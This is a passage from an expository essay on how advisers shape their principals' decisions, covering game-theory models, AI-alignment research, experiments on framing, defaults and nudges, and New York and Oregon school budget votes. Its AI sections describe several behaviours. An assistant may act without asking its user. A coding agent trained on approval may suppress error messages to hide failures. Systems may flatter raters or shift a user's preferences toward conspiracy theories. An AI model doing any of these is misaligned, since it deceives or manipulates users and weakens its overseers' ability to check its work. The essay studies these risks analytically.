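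In the full model, ministers can also choose what to look into, and they take more care to be right in the situation they think is more likely. The president therefore has a reason to prefer a minister who leans her way. Her best minister is about 60% sure of R if she is 70% sure, and 75% sure if she is 90% sure. In general, if her confidence in R is p, her best minister's is √p / (√p + √(1 − p)). A minister who leans too far toward L may do real research and still leave her worse off than if she had chosen R without advice.

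The result is the same whether the minister decides or only recommends. But it assumes that the president knows each candidate's opinion in advance, and a president who picks a minister for his opinion has delegated to him.

In Ilinov and colleagues' model, hiring a minister with different beliefs produces the same choices as hiring one with different preferences. They conclude that someone studying records of his decisions can't tell from how often he chooses policy R whether he expects it to work or just likes it.

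### Letting a human decide

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a paper in AI alignment, examines when an AI system would have reason to let a human overrule it. It models a robot whose only aim is to benefit a human but which doesn't know exactly what she wants. The robot is considering one action. It can take that action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

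Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. The robot's alternatives are then worth:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting, if she knows which case it is: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

If the robot waits for the human's decision, it gains 4 on average over acting at once, because she prevents a loss of 10 in 40% of cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is always best if the human decides rationally and the robot is unsure whether the action would help or harm her.

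That conclusion depends on the human being able to judge the proposal. If she allows good actions with probability g and bad ones with probability b, the expected value of waiting is 6g − 4b. The table compares four reviewers in this example.

| Reviewer | Good actions allowed | Bad actions allowed | Acceptance rate | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 0% | 60% | 6 |
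| Catches a quarter of bad actions | 100% | 75% | 90% | 3 |
| Refuses one in ten at random | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1.8 |
| Allows everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2 |

Two of these reviewers accept 90% of proposals. One of them improves on the value of 2 from letting the robot act at once, and the other lowers it. More generally, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that the robot never does better by waiting if the human's decision is unrelated to the value of the action.

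If the reviewer is equally accurate on good and bad actions and the stakes are symmetrical, as they are here, waiting for her improves the average result only when she is right more often than the robot's proposals are good. A reviewer who is right 70% of the time helps a robot whose proposals are good 60% of the time. If 99% of its proposals are good, even a reviewer who is right 98% of the time lowers the average result. The robot therefore has less reason to ask as it becomes more confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not let the child switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of robot beliefs and human error.

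### When the human sees only part of the situation

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the original game's assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. In their example, an AI assistant has obtained code to delete some of a user's files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is the legacy or modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

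| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks and can't tell the user which type of code it has. A user with version 1.0 would get −1 on average by approving, so she refuses. A user with version 2.0 approves because she would get +2 on average. The average result over all four cases is 1.

They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user follows the same rule as before, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4, or 1.75. She approves half the requests either way, so her acceptance rate wouldn't show that the assistant now decides half the cases by itself.

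If the assistant could tell her which type of code it had, she could make every decision herself and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues proved that an assistant able to pass on everything it has seen can always leave the decision to a rational user. But giving the user more information, or letting the two exchange a limited message, can make it optimal for the assistant to ask less often, even though their best achievable result never gets worse. How often an assistant asks is therefore a poor guide to how well it serves the user.

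All of these results assume that the agent wants exactly what the principal wants. Even such an agent might bypass her, so bypassing alone can't prove bad intent. But the results don't rule out that an agent whose preferences differ from hers would bypass her even when doing so didn't help her.

### Training for approval

Developers often train AI systems on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a system's outputs, and training makes the system more likely to produce what they would rate highly. If the raters can't see everything, training can favour work that merely looks good.

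A hypothetical coding agent has two methods. With the first, 80% of its programs work and the failures are obvious, so reviewers approve 80%. With the second, only 60% work, but the programs suppress error messages and reviewers notice just a quarter of the failures, so they approve 90%. Training for approval would favour the second method, which raises the acceptance rate by 10 points but lowers the share of working programs by 20 points. Garber and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Lang and others in which training for approval from raters who see only part of the situation can produce deceptive work with hidden flaws.

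The same pressure can affect tone. Language models often sound authoritative even when they are wrong, and Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) conjecture in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that this is because confident language led raters to approve incorrect answers. Imitation of confident human writing could also produce this tone.

### What counts as manipulation

Manipulation by an AI system had no agreed definition when Carroll and colleagues wrote. They identified four elements a definition might include: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

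A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. Researchers can sometimes establish this from the training set-up, without observing the system influence anyone. But a system may never learn to exploit an incentive, and it may pick up manipulative behavior from novels and internet posts without any incentive to manipulate. Carroll and colleagues still expect incentives to account for a large share of the manipulation that systems learn.

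Intent would separate deliberate patterns from accidents. On one definition, a system intends something if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. Researchers disagree about how to measure intent, especially in systems whose plans they can't inspect. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests workarounds, such as inferring intent from the designers, the product's purpose or the user, or asking whether someone could have foreseen the effect, as in negligence law. These make a case easier to prove, but showing that an effect was foreseeable doesn't show that the system planned it.

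Carroll and colleagues think any definition of manipulation probably has to include covertness, the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. They call influence persuasion if she knows about it and accepts it, and coercion if she knows about it and doesn't accept it. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) objected in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that some manipulation, such as a guilt trip, is open. It is also unclear what a person has to know for influence not to be covert. A minister may know that software ranked her options but not how it ranked them or what its developers trained it to do. Asking people whether a system influenced them doesn't settle this, because the question itself can prompt them to say yes.

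The remaining element, harm, requires a comparison. Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Applying this definition to a recommendation system requires choosing the alternative, which could be a random selection, a competitor's system or nothing at all. People also disagree about which changes in someone's beliefs are harmful. A definition that leaves out harm and counts all intentional influence as manipulation would include a tutoring program that teaches a student mathematics.

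Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor is a useful test of these definitions. He has an incentive to influence the judge and intends to do it, but he hides nothing from her. He also does not harm her by the definition above, since she would reach 70 correct verdicts with or without him. A definition that required all four elements would not count him as manipulative, although he obtains 30 convictions that she would reject if she knew the facts. Capture, as defined earlier, covers his case if she never agreed to let him choose the investigation that way.

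A system can also influence someone by leaving things out. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a search engine could hide results to serve its own objectives, and so exert coercive power over a user who relies on it. They class this as closer to coercion than manipulation because it changes only the user's options and leaves her ability to reason intact.

### When the principal's preferences change

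Estimating what a principal would choose if well informed is harder if the agent has changed what she wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, whose AI system can expose him to conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this, so the first exposure scores −100 by his standards. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and every later exposure scores +100 by his new standards. A system that maximises the total of these scores will therefore convert him if it looks more than two steps ahead, and Bob would approve afterwards.

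Having a system plan less far ahead removes this incentive but can create others. A system that considers only the next click has reason to offer clickbait, which a system with a longer view would avoid because users eventually lose trust. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight goals that designers might give a system and found a weakness in each.

| What the system maximises | Main weakness |
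|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment, by the person's preferences at that moment | Can reward making her easier to satisfy |
| Satisfaction by her final preferences | Ignores her earlier objections |
| Satisfaction by her initial preferences | Can prevent her from changing her mind, or leave her unhappy if she does |
| Satisfaction by the preferences she would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on them, and can still reward harmful influence |
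| Satisfaction at each moment, with no effect allowed on how her preferences develop | May rule out almost any action |
| Immediate satisfaction only | Still rewards influence that pays off at once |
| Satisfaction by preferences that the designers consider correct | Someone has to decide which those are |
| A result that every preference she might come to hold would rate at least as highly as inaction | Often leaves inaction as the only choice |

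They place standard training on human feedback close to the second goal, because people rate an answer after reading it. The system may then gain from flattering the rater or hiding information, as long as the rater ends up satisfied.

The example of Bob raises the same difficulty as Lukes's third face of power, because the influence also produced the approval. Carroll, Foote and colleagues note that a different story with the same mathematical structure as Bob's can make the influence look desirable, so the model alone doesn't determine which of his preferences should count. An investigator could ask a principal beforehand what kinds of influence she would welcome, and afterwards whether she approves of the change. If she approves only afterwards, it remains unclear whether the influence was acceptable.

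Designers could try to remove the system's incentive to change people's preferences instead of deciding which preferences are right. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) proposed this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* for "delicate state", the parts of the world where goals are hard to specify and deliberate action can easily do damage. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Their method gives the system credit only for effects that don't pass through the delicate state.

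Suppose a recommender can show a user one of two videos. The first leads her to watch five videos in total. The second leads her to watch three, but it also changes her tastes so that she watches four more later. A system rewarded for total views would choose the second, which leads to seven. Under a path-specific objective, designers calculate the system's reward using the tastes she would have had under some default action. If the four extra views come only from the change in her tastes, the reward for the second video is three, so the system chooses the first.

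A system trained this way has no incentive to change the user's tastes, but it may still change them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only if these side effects are unlikely to be bad, and that proving this is an open problem. Except within a single step, experiments can't identify most of the effects the method needs to separate. Designers must therefore rely on a model of how the system affects people, and an error in that model could leave the incentive to change tastes in place.

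The method suits a recommender better than an adviser, because an adviser is supposed to change what the principal believes. If designers treated all of a minister's beliefs as delicate, an AI system would get no credit for the good that came from warning her that a bridge was unsafe.

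## Experiments with human advisers

Theorists choose how the principal in a model reasons, but experimenters can find out how people respond by giving comparable people the same decision and changing only the adviser's contribution.

### The flying club's agenda

In the 1970s Michael Levine and Charles Plott belonged to a large flying club that had to choose the size and composition of its fleet. As they explain in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), members had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred in early discussions, but disagreed strongly about those that remained. The club would meet once and decide by majority vote. It could not vote on every fleet, so it needed a series of questions to narrow the list. Levine and Plott had a chance to shape the agenda, so they designed the questions to lead to a fleet they wanted, and the club chose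 it.

As a simplified example, suppose 100 members choose between a fleet of small planes, a fleet of large planes and a mixed fleet.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Small | Mixed | Large |
| 35 | Large | Mixed | Small |
| 25 | Mixed | Large | Small |

The mixed fleet would beat the small one by 60 votes to 40 and the large one by 65 to 35. Suppose the chair can start with either of two reasonable-sounding questions, and members honestly vote for whichever answer keeps their favourite in the running. If he first asks whether the club should own any large planes, 60 say yes, which eliminates the small fleet, and the mixed fleet then beats the large one. If he first asks whether all the planes should be of one type, the 75 members whose favourite is a uniform fleet say yes, which eliminates the mixed fleet, and large planes then beat small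 ones by 60 to 40.

The agenda designer must guess how members will vote on questions that settle only part of the matter. Levine and Plott assumed that some members vote for the group containing their favourite option, some vote against the group containing their least favourite, and some compare the average value of the two groups. In the example, if everyone followed the second rule, all 100 members would reject a uniform fleet and the chair's trick would fail.

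A single meeting can't prove that the agenda made the difference, because the club might have bought the same fleet anyway. Levine and Plott therefore ran laboratory committees, where they could set members' preferences by paying them different amounts for different outcomes, and then vary the agenda. *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978) concludes that this research "leaves little doubt" that the agenda can strongly influence a group's final choice when the group eliminates options in sequence. However, this was clearly true only where the experimenters severely limited conversation between members. In the example, the 65 members who prefer the mixed fleet to the large one could save the mixed fleet by agreeing to vote against a uniform fleet, and a real committee that talks beforehand may discover this.

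A chair can also keep members' support by returning favours. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy let the chairs of laboratory committees set the order of votes on a known series of proposals. The chairs chose orders that suited themselves, but other members punished them only weakly because chairs returned support more often than ordinary members did.

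### Wording, defaults, order and middle options

The best-known experiment on wording is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked people to choose between two hypothetical programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One programme had a certain result, and the other was a gamble with the same expected number of deaths. When the certain result was described as 200 people being saved, 72% chose it. When the same result was described as 400 people dying, only 22% did.

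The literature on defaults is much larger. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each dataset compared an opt-out arrangement, where people get an option unless they refuse it, with an opt-in arrangement, where they have to ask for it. In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, people ended up with the option about 27 percentage points more often when it was the default. This is close to a steering effect as defined earlier, since the two arrangements differed only in which option they favoured.

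The effect was positive and statistically significant in 46 of the 58 datasets, unclear in ten and negative in two. The average effect does not show how any one person behaves. It could mean that 27% of people always take the default and the rest ignore it, or that everyone is somewhat more likely to take it. An investigator interested in one minister would need to observe her over many decisions.

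Defaults worked better when people read them as a recommendation from whoever designed the choice, or as the status quo. A principal who accepts a default because she thinks her adviser chose it carefully is deferring to him, which may be reasonable. Accepting it because she is in a hurry is harder to justify. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) reports that short decision times increased the advantage of defaults that automatically selected the desired action, and that the advantage was trivial or absent when people took longer. If this carries over to government, ministers are easier to steer with defaults when they are short of time.

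Making an option the default can also change how attractive it seems. In eye-tracking experiments with simple two-option choices, *The golden halo of defaults in simple choices* found that people paid attention to the options differently and valued the default more highly, rather than just taking it quickly to save effort. This boost increased choices of pleasurable products but had limited effects when the default was a practical one.

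Order affects even expert readers. The US National Bureau of Economic Research used to email its new working papers to more than 20,000 subscribers in an order unrelated to their quality. *It's Good to Be First* (Feenberg and colleagues, 2017) found that the paper at the top of the list was about 30% more likely to be viewed, downloaded and cited over the next two years. *Nudge to Nobesity II* (Dayan and Bar-Hillel, 2011) tested rearranged menus and found that dishes were up to twice as popular at the beginning or end of their category as in the middle. In both cases people could pick several items or had little reason to care which one they picked, so the effect on a decision between two serious policies may be smaller.

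Being in the middle helps an option when the options differ by degree, as in Kissinger's account of the papers that departments wrote for presidents. *Choice in Context* (Simonson and Tversky, 1992) asked one group to choose between a $170 camera and a $240 camera, and the group split evenly. A second group could also choose a $470 camera, and 22% chose the cheapest, 57% the middle one and 21% the most expensive. Among people who chose one of the original two cameras, the share choosing the $240 model rose from 50% to 72%.

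This gives some support to Kissinger's suspicion, but the expensive camera was a real alternative that a fifth of the group wanted. Two absurd extremes might not have the same effect on a president, who may notice that they are absurd. People may also learn from the range. A buyer who knows little about cameras can reasonably infer from a $470 model that some people need more than the cheapest one offers. That inference goes wrong when someone assembled the range to sell the middle option.

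### The dispute over nudges

Defaults and reordering are nudges, which change how a choice is presented without forbidding any option or changing its price much. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) combined more than 200 studies with over two million participants. It measured effects in standard deviations (d), which allows comparison between studies with different outcomes. The average effect was 0.45, later corrected to 0.43. If outcomes follow a bell curve, an effect of this size means that the average person in a nudged group scores higher than about 67% of people in a group without the nudge.

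The average comes mostly from published studies, and researchers are more likely to publish a nudge that works. Small studies give noisy results, so the published ones may be those in which chance exaggerated the effect. Mertens and colleagues found signs of this bias and showed how far the average would fall if it were moderate or severe, but they thought the evidence only partly supported the severe case. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, considered the bias severe. Their method combines several statistical models of the bias and gives more weight to those that best predict the data. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections to the same data.

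| Analysis | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues, no correction | 0.43 |
| Mertens and colleagues, assuming moderate bias | 0.31 |
| Mertens and colleagues, assuming severe bias | 0.08 |
| Maier and colleagues, all estimates | 0.04 |
| Maier and colleagues, most precise estimate from each study | 0.11 |
| Szaszi and colleagues, three corrections | −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08 |

The title of Maier and colleagues' paper is easy to misread. For nudges as a whole, their main analysis gave almost equal support to an average effect and to none, and the version with the most precise estimates weakly favoured an effect. They did find evidence against an average effect for nudges that supply information and for those that help people carry out their intentions, such as reminders. The third type, which changes the structure of the choice through defaults, effort or the range of options,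 matters most for agenda-setting. Their corrected estimate for this type was 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43, and they called the evidence undecided. Szaszi and colleagues named defaults as one of the few exceptions to their own pessimism about nudges.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes both near-zero averages. About 91% of the estimates in the data are positive. The correction models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. A curve centred near zero includes many negative effects, so the models imply that researchers found these and didn't publish them. But the data would look much the same if most nudges had small positive effects, a few had large ones and hardly any backfired. Using a method that doesn't assume a bell curve, Replication Index estimated a corrected average of 0.37 among positive results, with a range from 0.14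 to 0.60. This average covers less than the original one because it excludes nudges that seemed to backfire.

Trials outside universities still give some reason for caution. In *Meaningless Means #2*, Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) discuss research in which nudges had an average effect of 8.7 percentage points in academic publications and 1.4 points in trials run with American governments. They argue that neither average means much when the studies differ so widely. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) corrected for publication bias in studies of climate-related interventions and reached the conclusion in their title, *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*.

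For capture, the variation in nudges' effects matters more than the average. A government trying to influence millions of people needs to know whether a typical nudge works, but an official trying to influence one minister needs only one device that works on her, and he can learn from experience which one. Assuming severe publication bias, Szaszi and colleagues estimate that 95% of the effects lie within 1.00 of an average of 0.08, although the bias itself may account for some of that spread. Some nudges could therefore be very effective and others could backfire badly, even though the average is near zero.

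The effect of nudges may also be limited. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reviews the research and reports that a person's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether she already wanted the option, but not on whether someone tells her about the nudge. If so, nudges mostly help people do what they were already inclined to do. That makes them a poor tool for moving a principal far from her informed choice, though they could still decide which option she takes when she is nearly indifferent.

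### How much weight people give to advice

Psychologists usually study advice with the judge-advisor design. A participant, called the judge, first makes an estimate alone, such as the year of a historical event. She then sees an adviser's estimate and may revise her own. The weight of advice is the distance she moves divided by the distance she could have moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

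If a judge starts at 100, receives advice of 200 and ends at 130, she has moved 30 of the 100 points toward the advice, so the weight she gave it is 0.3. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely. When the judge and adviser are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, a weight of 0.5 is best because averaging the two estimates cancels some of the errors.

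*A Meta-Analysis of the Weight of Advice in Decision-Making* (Bailey et al., 2022) found an average weight of about 0.4, meaning that people moved, on average, about 40% of the way from their own estimate to the adviser's. *Strategies for Revising Judgment* (Soll and Larrick, 2009) showed that such averages can mislead, because people often keep their own estimate or switch to the adviser's instead of combining them. An average of 0.4 could come from everyone moving 40% of the way, or from 40% of people adopting the advice and the rest ignoring it.

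People discount advice in the laboratory but approve 90% of recommendations at work. One reason is that a small change in an estimate can reverse a decision. Suppose many transport ministers each face a bridge like the one described earlier, and each will replace hers if she thinks repairs would cost more than £120 million. Their first estimates are spread evenly between £60 million and £140 million, so without advice a quarter of them would choose replacement. An engineer who favours replacement tells each of them that repairs would cost £200 million. If each minister gives his figure a weight of 0.3 and her own 0.7, the 68% who started above about £86 million end above £120 million and choose replacement. If an engineer who favours repair says £50 million instead, every estimate ends below £120 million and none of them chooses replacement. The steering effect is 68 percentage points, although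 every minister gave her own estimate more than twice as much weight as the engineer's.

The judge also gives her own estimate before she hears any advice. A minister usually has no figure of her own to weigh against the paper when it arrives. The adviser in a laboratory is often another participant who knows no more than the judge, while an engineer has inspected the bridge. If the minister disagreed with him, she would have to send the paper back and wait for another one, whereas the judge only has to type a different number.

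### Judges and politicians

Influences that work on students can also work on professionals. *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) reports that prosecutors' demands influenced the sentences German legal professionals chose, even when the demands seemed random. In one experiment, participants read about a shoplifter and a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, which they were told had been set at random. Those who saw the lower demand gave about four months on average, and those who saw the higher one gave about six. In another experiment, participants set the demand themselves by rolling a pair of dice, which the experimenters had loaded to total three or nine. The average sentences were about five and eight months, respectively.

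A six-month difference in the demand thus changed the sentence by two to three months, or a third to a half of the difference. That is similar to the weight people give to ordinary advice, but a dice roll contains no information, so the effect can't be reasonable deference. The usual explanation is anchoring, in which people's estimates shift toward a number they have just considered. But each experiment had only a few dozen participants, who read a written case and did not sentence a real defendant.

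An acceptance rate would not show this effect. No participant had to adopt the demand, and those who saw a nine-month demand gave sentences that averaged less than nine months. Someone who counted how often real courts imposed exactly the sentence prosecutors requested could conclude that the judges were independent. A prosecutor who understood anchoring would ask for more than he wanted, much like the military planners who expected the White House to halve their numbers.

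Experiments with politicians come closer to the case of ministers and officials. Blom-Hansen, Baekgaard and Serritzlew (2021), in *How Bureaucrats Shape Political Decisions*, used survey experiments with Danish local politicians to study how policy information from officials can influence political decisions. Sheffer and colleagues (2018), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The wording of a problem strongly affected the risks these politicians were willing to take. They were also more inclined than ordinary citizens to keep a policy when it was described as the status quo. An official can therefore make his favoured option more attractive to politicians if he can describe it as the existing policy, and experience in office doesn't seem to protect them against this.

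Politicians are harder to persuade when they already have a firm view. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) asked 954 Danish politicians to interpret information about how well public services performed. The politicians tended to misread evidence that conflicted with their attitudes, such as their views on whether private companies should provide these services. Giving them more evidence made them rely on their attitudes more, which was the opposite of what Baekgaard and colleagues expected. An official probably has most influence on technical questions about which the politician has no prior opinion, and these are also the questions she has most reason to delegate.

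### Disclosing a conflict of interest

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that telling the principal about an adviser's interests can leave the principal worse off, although it seems protective. Participants estimated the value of coins in jars that they saw only briefly, and earned more if they were accurate. Advisers could examine the jars more closely. Some advisers also earned more when the participant's estimate was accurate, while others earned more when it was high.

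| Adviser's pay | Average advice | Average final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | About $16 | About $14 |
| For high estimates, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| For high estimates, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Participants discounted the advice by about $6 when they knew about the conflict, compared with $3 when they didn't. But the advisers had raised their advice by $4, which more than cancelled the extra discount. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers have a reason to inflate their figures when they expect listeners to discount them, and may also feel freer to exaggerate once listeners have had fair warning.

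Disclosing a conflict of interest can also put pressure on the person being advised. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) had people choose between two options, the worse of which would benefit their adviser. People who learned of the adviser's interest trusted his advice less but were more likely to follow it. Some felt that refusing would imply he was corrupt or deny him a benefit he had openly said he wanted. The pressure weakened when someone else disclosed the interest, when people could decide in private, and when they could change their minds later.

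In that experiment, acceptance rose while trust fell. The result also complicates the test of consent proposed earlier, because the principal may agree out of politeness if the agent himself tells her how he chooses and waits for her answer. An investigator would get a better answer by asking her privately and giving her time to reconsider.

Later studies found that disclosure does not always do harm. *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) found neither harm nor benefit. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid it, so their advice was less biased. Disclosure therefore seems more promising when advisers can give up the interest than when it comes with the job, as it does for a department that runs the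 railways.

### Relationships, stakes and reputation

Most of these experiments bring strangers together for an hour or less, so they have no time to learn each other's habits. A minister may work with the same senior official for years, which could weaken or strengthen the effect of the official's framing. She might learn that he always puts his favourite option in the middle and start to look at the others more carefully. But he might also learn that she never reads past the first page, and use that to steer her choice.

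Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, studied reputation on a small scale by letting participants see how accurate their advisers had been. Advisers' reputations formed quickly and were easier to lose than to gain. But the participants could compare each piece of advice with a correct answer. A minister may wait ten years to learn whether a bridge needed replacing, and she will never learn what would have happened under the other option. An adviser whose errors stay hidden for that long has less reason to protect his reputation for accuracy and may care more about seeming helpful.

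The stakes in these experiments are also lower. A participant who follows bad advice about a jar of coins loses a few dollars, and a politician who answers a survey loses nothing. Larger stakes could lead people to think for longer, which would weaken the effect of defaults if White and colleagues are right. They could equally make a principal more eager to have an expert's recommendation on file in case the decision goes wrong. Some studies of defaults involve real and important choices, such as whether to save for retirement, but the people in them were choosing for themselves and did not have to explain their choices to anyone.

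A one-off experiment would also misrepresent Alonso and Matouschek's principal, who approves inflated requests for the sake of later periods. Given a single request, she would cut it to the size she wanted. She would look more independent than she is in her usual job, and the experimenter would miss the arrangement that explains her approvals.

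## Approval records and natural experiments in human institutions

Outside the laboratory, most institutions leave only a record of what someone proposed and whether the principal approved it. School budgets in New York State form one of the largest records of this kind. Each spring, school boards propose budgets, which voters in most districts approve or reject. After a defeat, a board can resubmit the same budget, submit a different one, or adopt a contingency budget, which state law restricts. If the second budget fails too, the board must adopt a contingency budget.

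Evdokimov (2022), in *The Coase Conjecture and Agreement Rules in Policy Bargaining*, reports that New York voters rejected between 0.7% and 2.4% of initial school budgets a year from 2015 to 2019, but between 16.7% and 33.3% of revised ones. The second range seems to leave out 2017, when budgets passed in all five second votes, according to the New York State School Boards Association's *School Budget Revote Success Rates*. Over the five years, voters rejected budgets in 10 of 51 second votes, or about 20%.

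A second vote takes place only where the first budget failed, so it selects the districts with the most reluctant voters or the most ambitious boards. The higher defeat rate in second votes therefore doesn't show that voters assert themselves more the second time. The low defeat rate in first votes is just as hard to interpret, because boards will rarely lose if they propose what the typical voter wants, or if they know the most that voters will accept and propose that.

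The approval rate also changes for reasons unrelated to who is in control. *Why Do School District Budget Referenda Fail?* (Ehrenberg, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2004) found that the share of New York districts passing their budgets ranged from under 70% in 1978 and 1994 to over 90% in 1984, 1998 and 1999. It estimated that an extra percentage point of growth in real incomes raised the share by about 0.7 points. A recession can therefore lower the approval rate and make voters look more independent, even if they have no more power over the agenda than before.

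New York limits how fast a school district can raise its property tax, and a board that wants to exceed the limit needs 60% of the vote. In May 2026 voters approved 645 budgets and defeated 29, according to *Fact Sheet 26-10 95.7 Percent Passage Rate for School Budgets 2026* (2026) from NYSUT, the state teachers' union. Only 40 boards had tried to exceed the limit. The preliminary count in NYSSBA's *Voters approve 96% of school district budgets* (2026) puts the approval rate at 98% for budgets within the limit and 66% for the others. If half of all boards had tried to exceed the limit, with the same approval rates, the overall rate would have been 82%. The 96% rate therefore depends heavily on most boards' choice to stay within the limit.

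### What the margin of victory adds

A school board that asks for the largest budget voters will approve should win narrowly, because a comfortable win means it could have asked for more. If it instead proposes the median voter's favourite budget, it will often win easily. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (Romer, Rosenthal and Munley, 1987) used this difference to study 544 New York districts in the 1975–76 school year, when 142 boards lost their first vote.

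The average Yes vote was 63%. Small districts tended to pass their budgets by overwhelming margins, while the Yes vote in large ones averaged close to 50%, as it would if their boards were proposing the largest budgets that could pass. When a board lost and tried again, the second Yes vote averaged about 50% in districts of every size. Boards that had only misjudged the median voter the first time should have come back with a widely popular budget.

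But voters' preferences may also vary more in large districts, and that alone narrows the margin. Suppose a board proposes spending 50, the median voter's favourite, and spending falls to 40 if voters refuse. Everyone whose favourite is above 45 will vote yes. The budget gets 92% of the vote if favourites are spread evenly between 44 and 56, but 58% if they are spread evenly between 20 and 80. Romer and colleagues concluded that variety among voters was probably the main reason for the narrow margins in large districts. They still estimated that a district with 10,000 students would spend 9.6% more per student than a similar one with 1,000, and more ambitious boards may explain part of that difference.

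### Oregon, where refusal cost some voters more than others

In the setter model described earlier, a board can get a larger budget approved when refusal leaves voters worse off. New York is a poor place to test this because contingency budgets usually keep the schools running. In Oregon in the 1970s, the amount a district could spend without a vote varied widely. It was too small to keep the schools open in many districts, but so large in Portland that the board usually didn't hold a vote.

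According to Romer and colleagues' summary of the results, districts where a no vote threatened to close the schools spent about 15% more per student than districts that could only just avoid closure. Districts that held no vote spent, as a group, over 99% of what the law allowed, as the model predicts for a board that wants to spend more but can't win approval.

Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, followed the sequence of votes in 111 Oregon districts in 1971. Voters approved 69 budgets on the first try, 25 on the second, 13 on the third and 4 on the fourth. The acceptance rate was 100% counting only final results, but 64% (111 of 174) counting every vote.

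Most boards cut their requests little or not at all between votes. Of the 42 that lost the first time, 16 resubmitted the same amount, 3 asked for slightly more, and only 10 cut their request by more than 2%. Ladha and colleagues suggest that turnout rose among people who wanted the budget to pass, and that some opponents changed their minds as closure came nearer. Something similar may have happened in Ogdensburg, New York, in 2026. According to NYSUT (2026), the teachers' union telephoned and canvassed its members after an unexpected defeat, turnout doubled, and the budget passed.

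The Oregon estimates also suggest that voters were poorly informed. Each district received state aid even if voters refused the budget, but Ladha and colleagues found that voters behaved as if almost none of it existed. The threat of closure seemed to apply when voters thought the district would have less than about $211 per student without their approval. Aid alone averaged $229 per student, and almost no district would have been below the threshold if voters had taken aid into account, so the boards' threat depended largely on the voters' mistake. This makes the case look more like capture than the setter model does, since the voter in that model knows what refusal would mean. But Ladha and colleagues inferred voters' beliefs from spending rather than asking them, and a different model of what voters wanted could give a different answer.

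Comparing districts on either side of the closure threshold assumes that they would otherwise have wanted similar budgets, which is debatable because the thresholds weren't assigned at random. A change in the law provides a better comparison because the same districts faced two different reversion points, although other changes in the late 1980s could also have affected spending. From 1987 to 1990, Oregon guaranteed every district at least its previous year's spending, not adjusted for inflation, if voters rejected the board's budget. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this "safety net" sharply limited boards' ability to win large budgets by threatening something worse.

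New York offers a natural experiment on the effect of giving voters the right to refuse a budget. The boards of small-city school districts once set budgets without a public vote, but from 1998 they had to hold one. In *Fiscal effects of budget referendums*, Nguyen-Hoang compared how spending changed in these districts and in similar ones whose rules stayed the same. The small-city districts cut spending on teaching and had more students per teacher, but they preserved spending on administration. This estimate assumes that spending in the two groups would have followed the same path without the new law. If so, the vote restrained the boards, but the boards still chose what to cut. Voters seem unlikely to have chosen to protect administration, but they could vote only on the total, not on how it was divided.

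### Agencies that Congress rarely overrules

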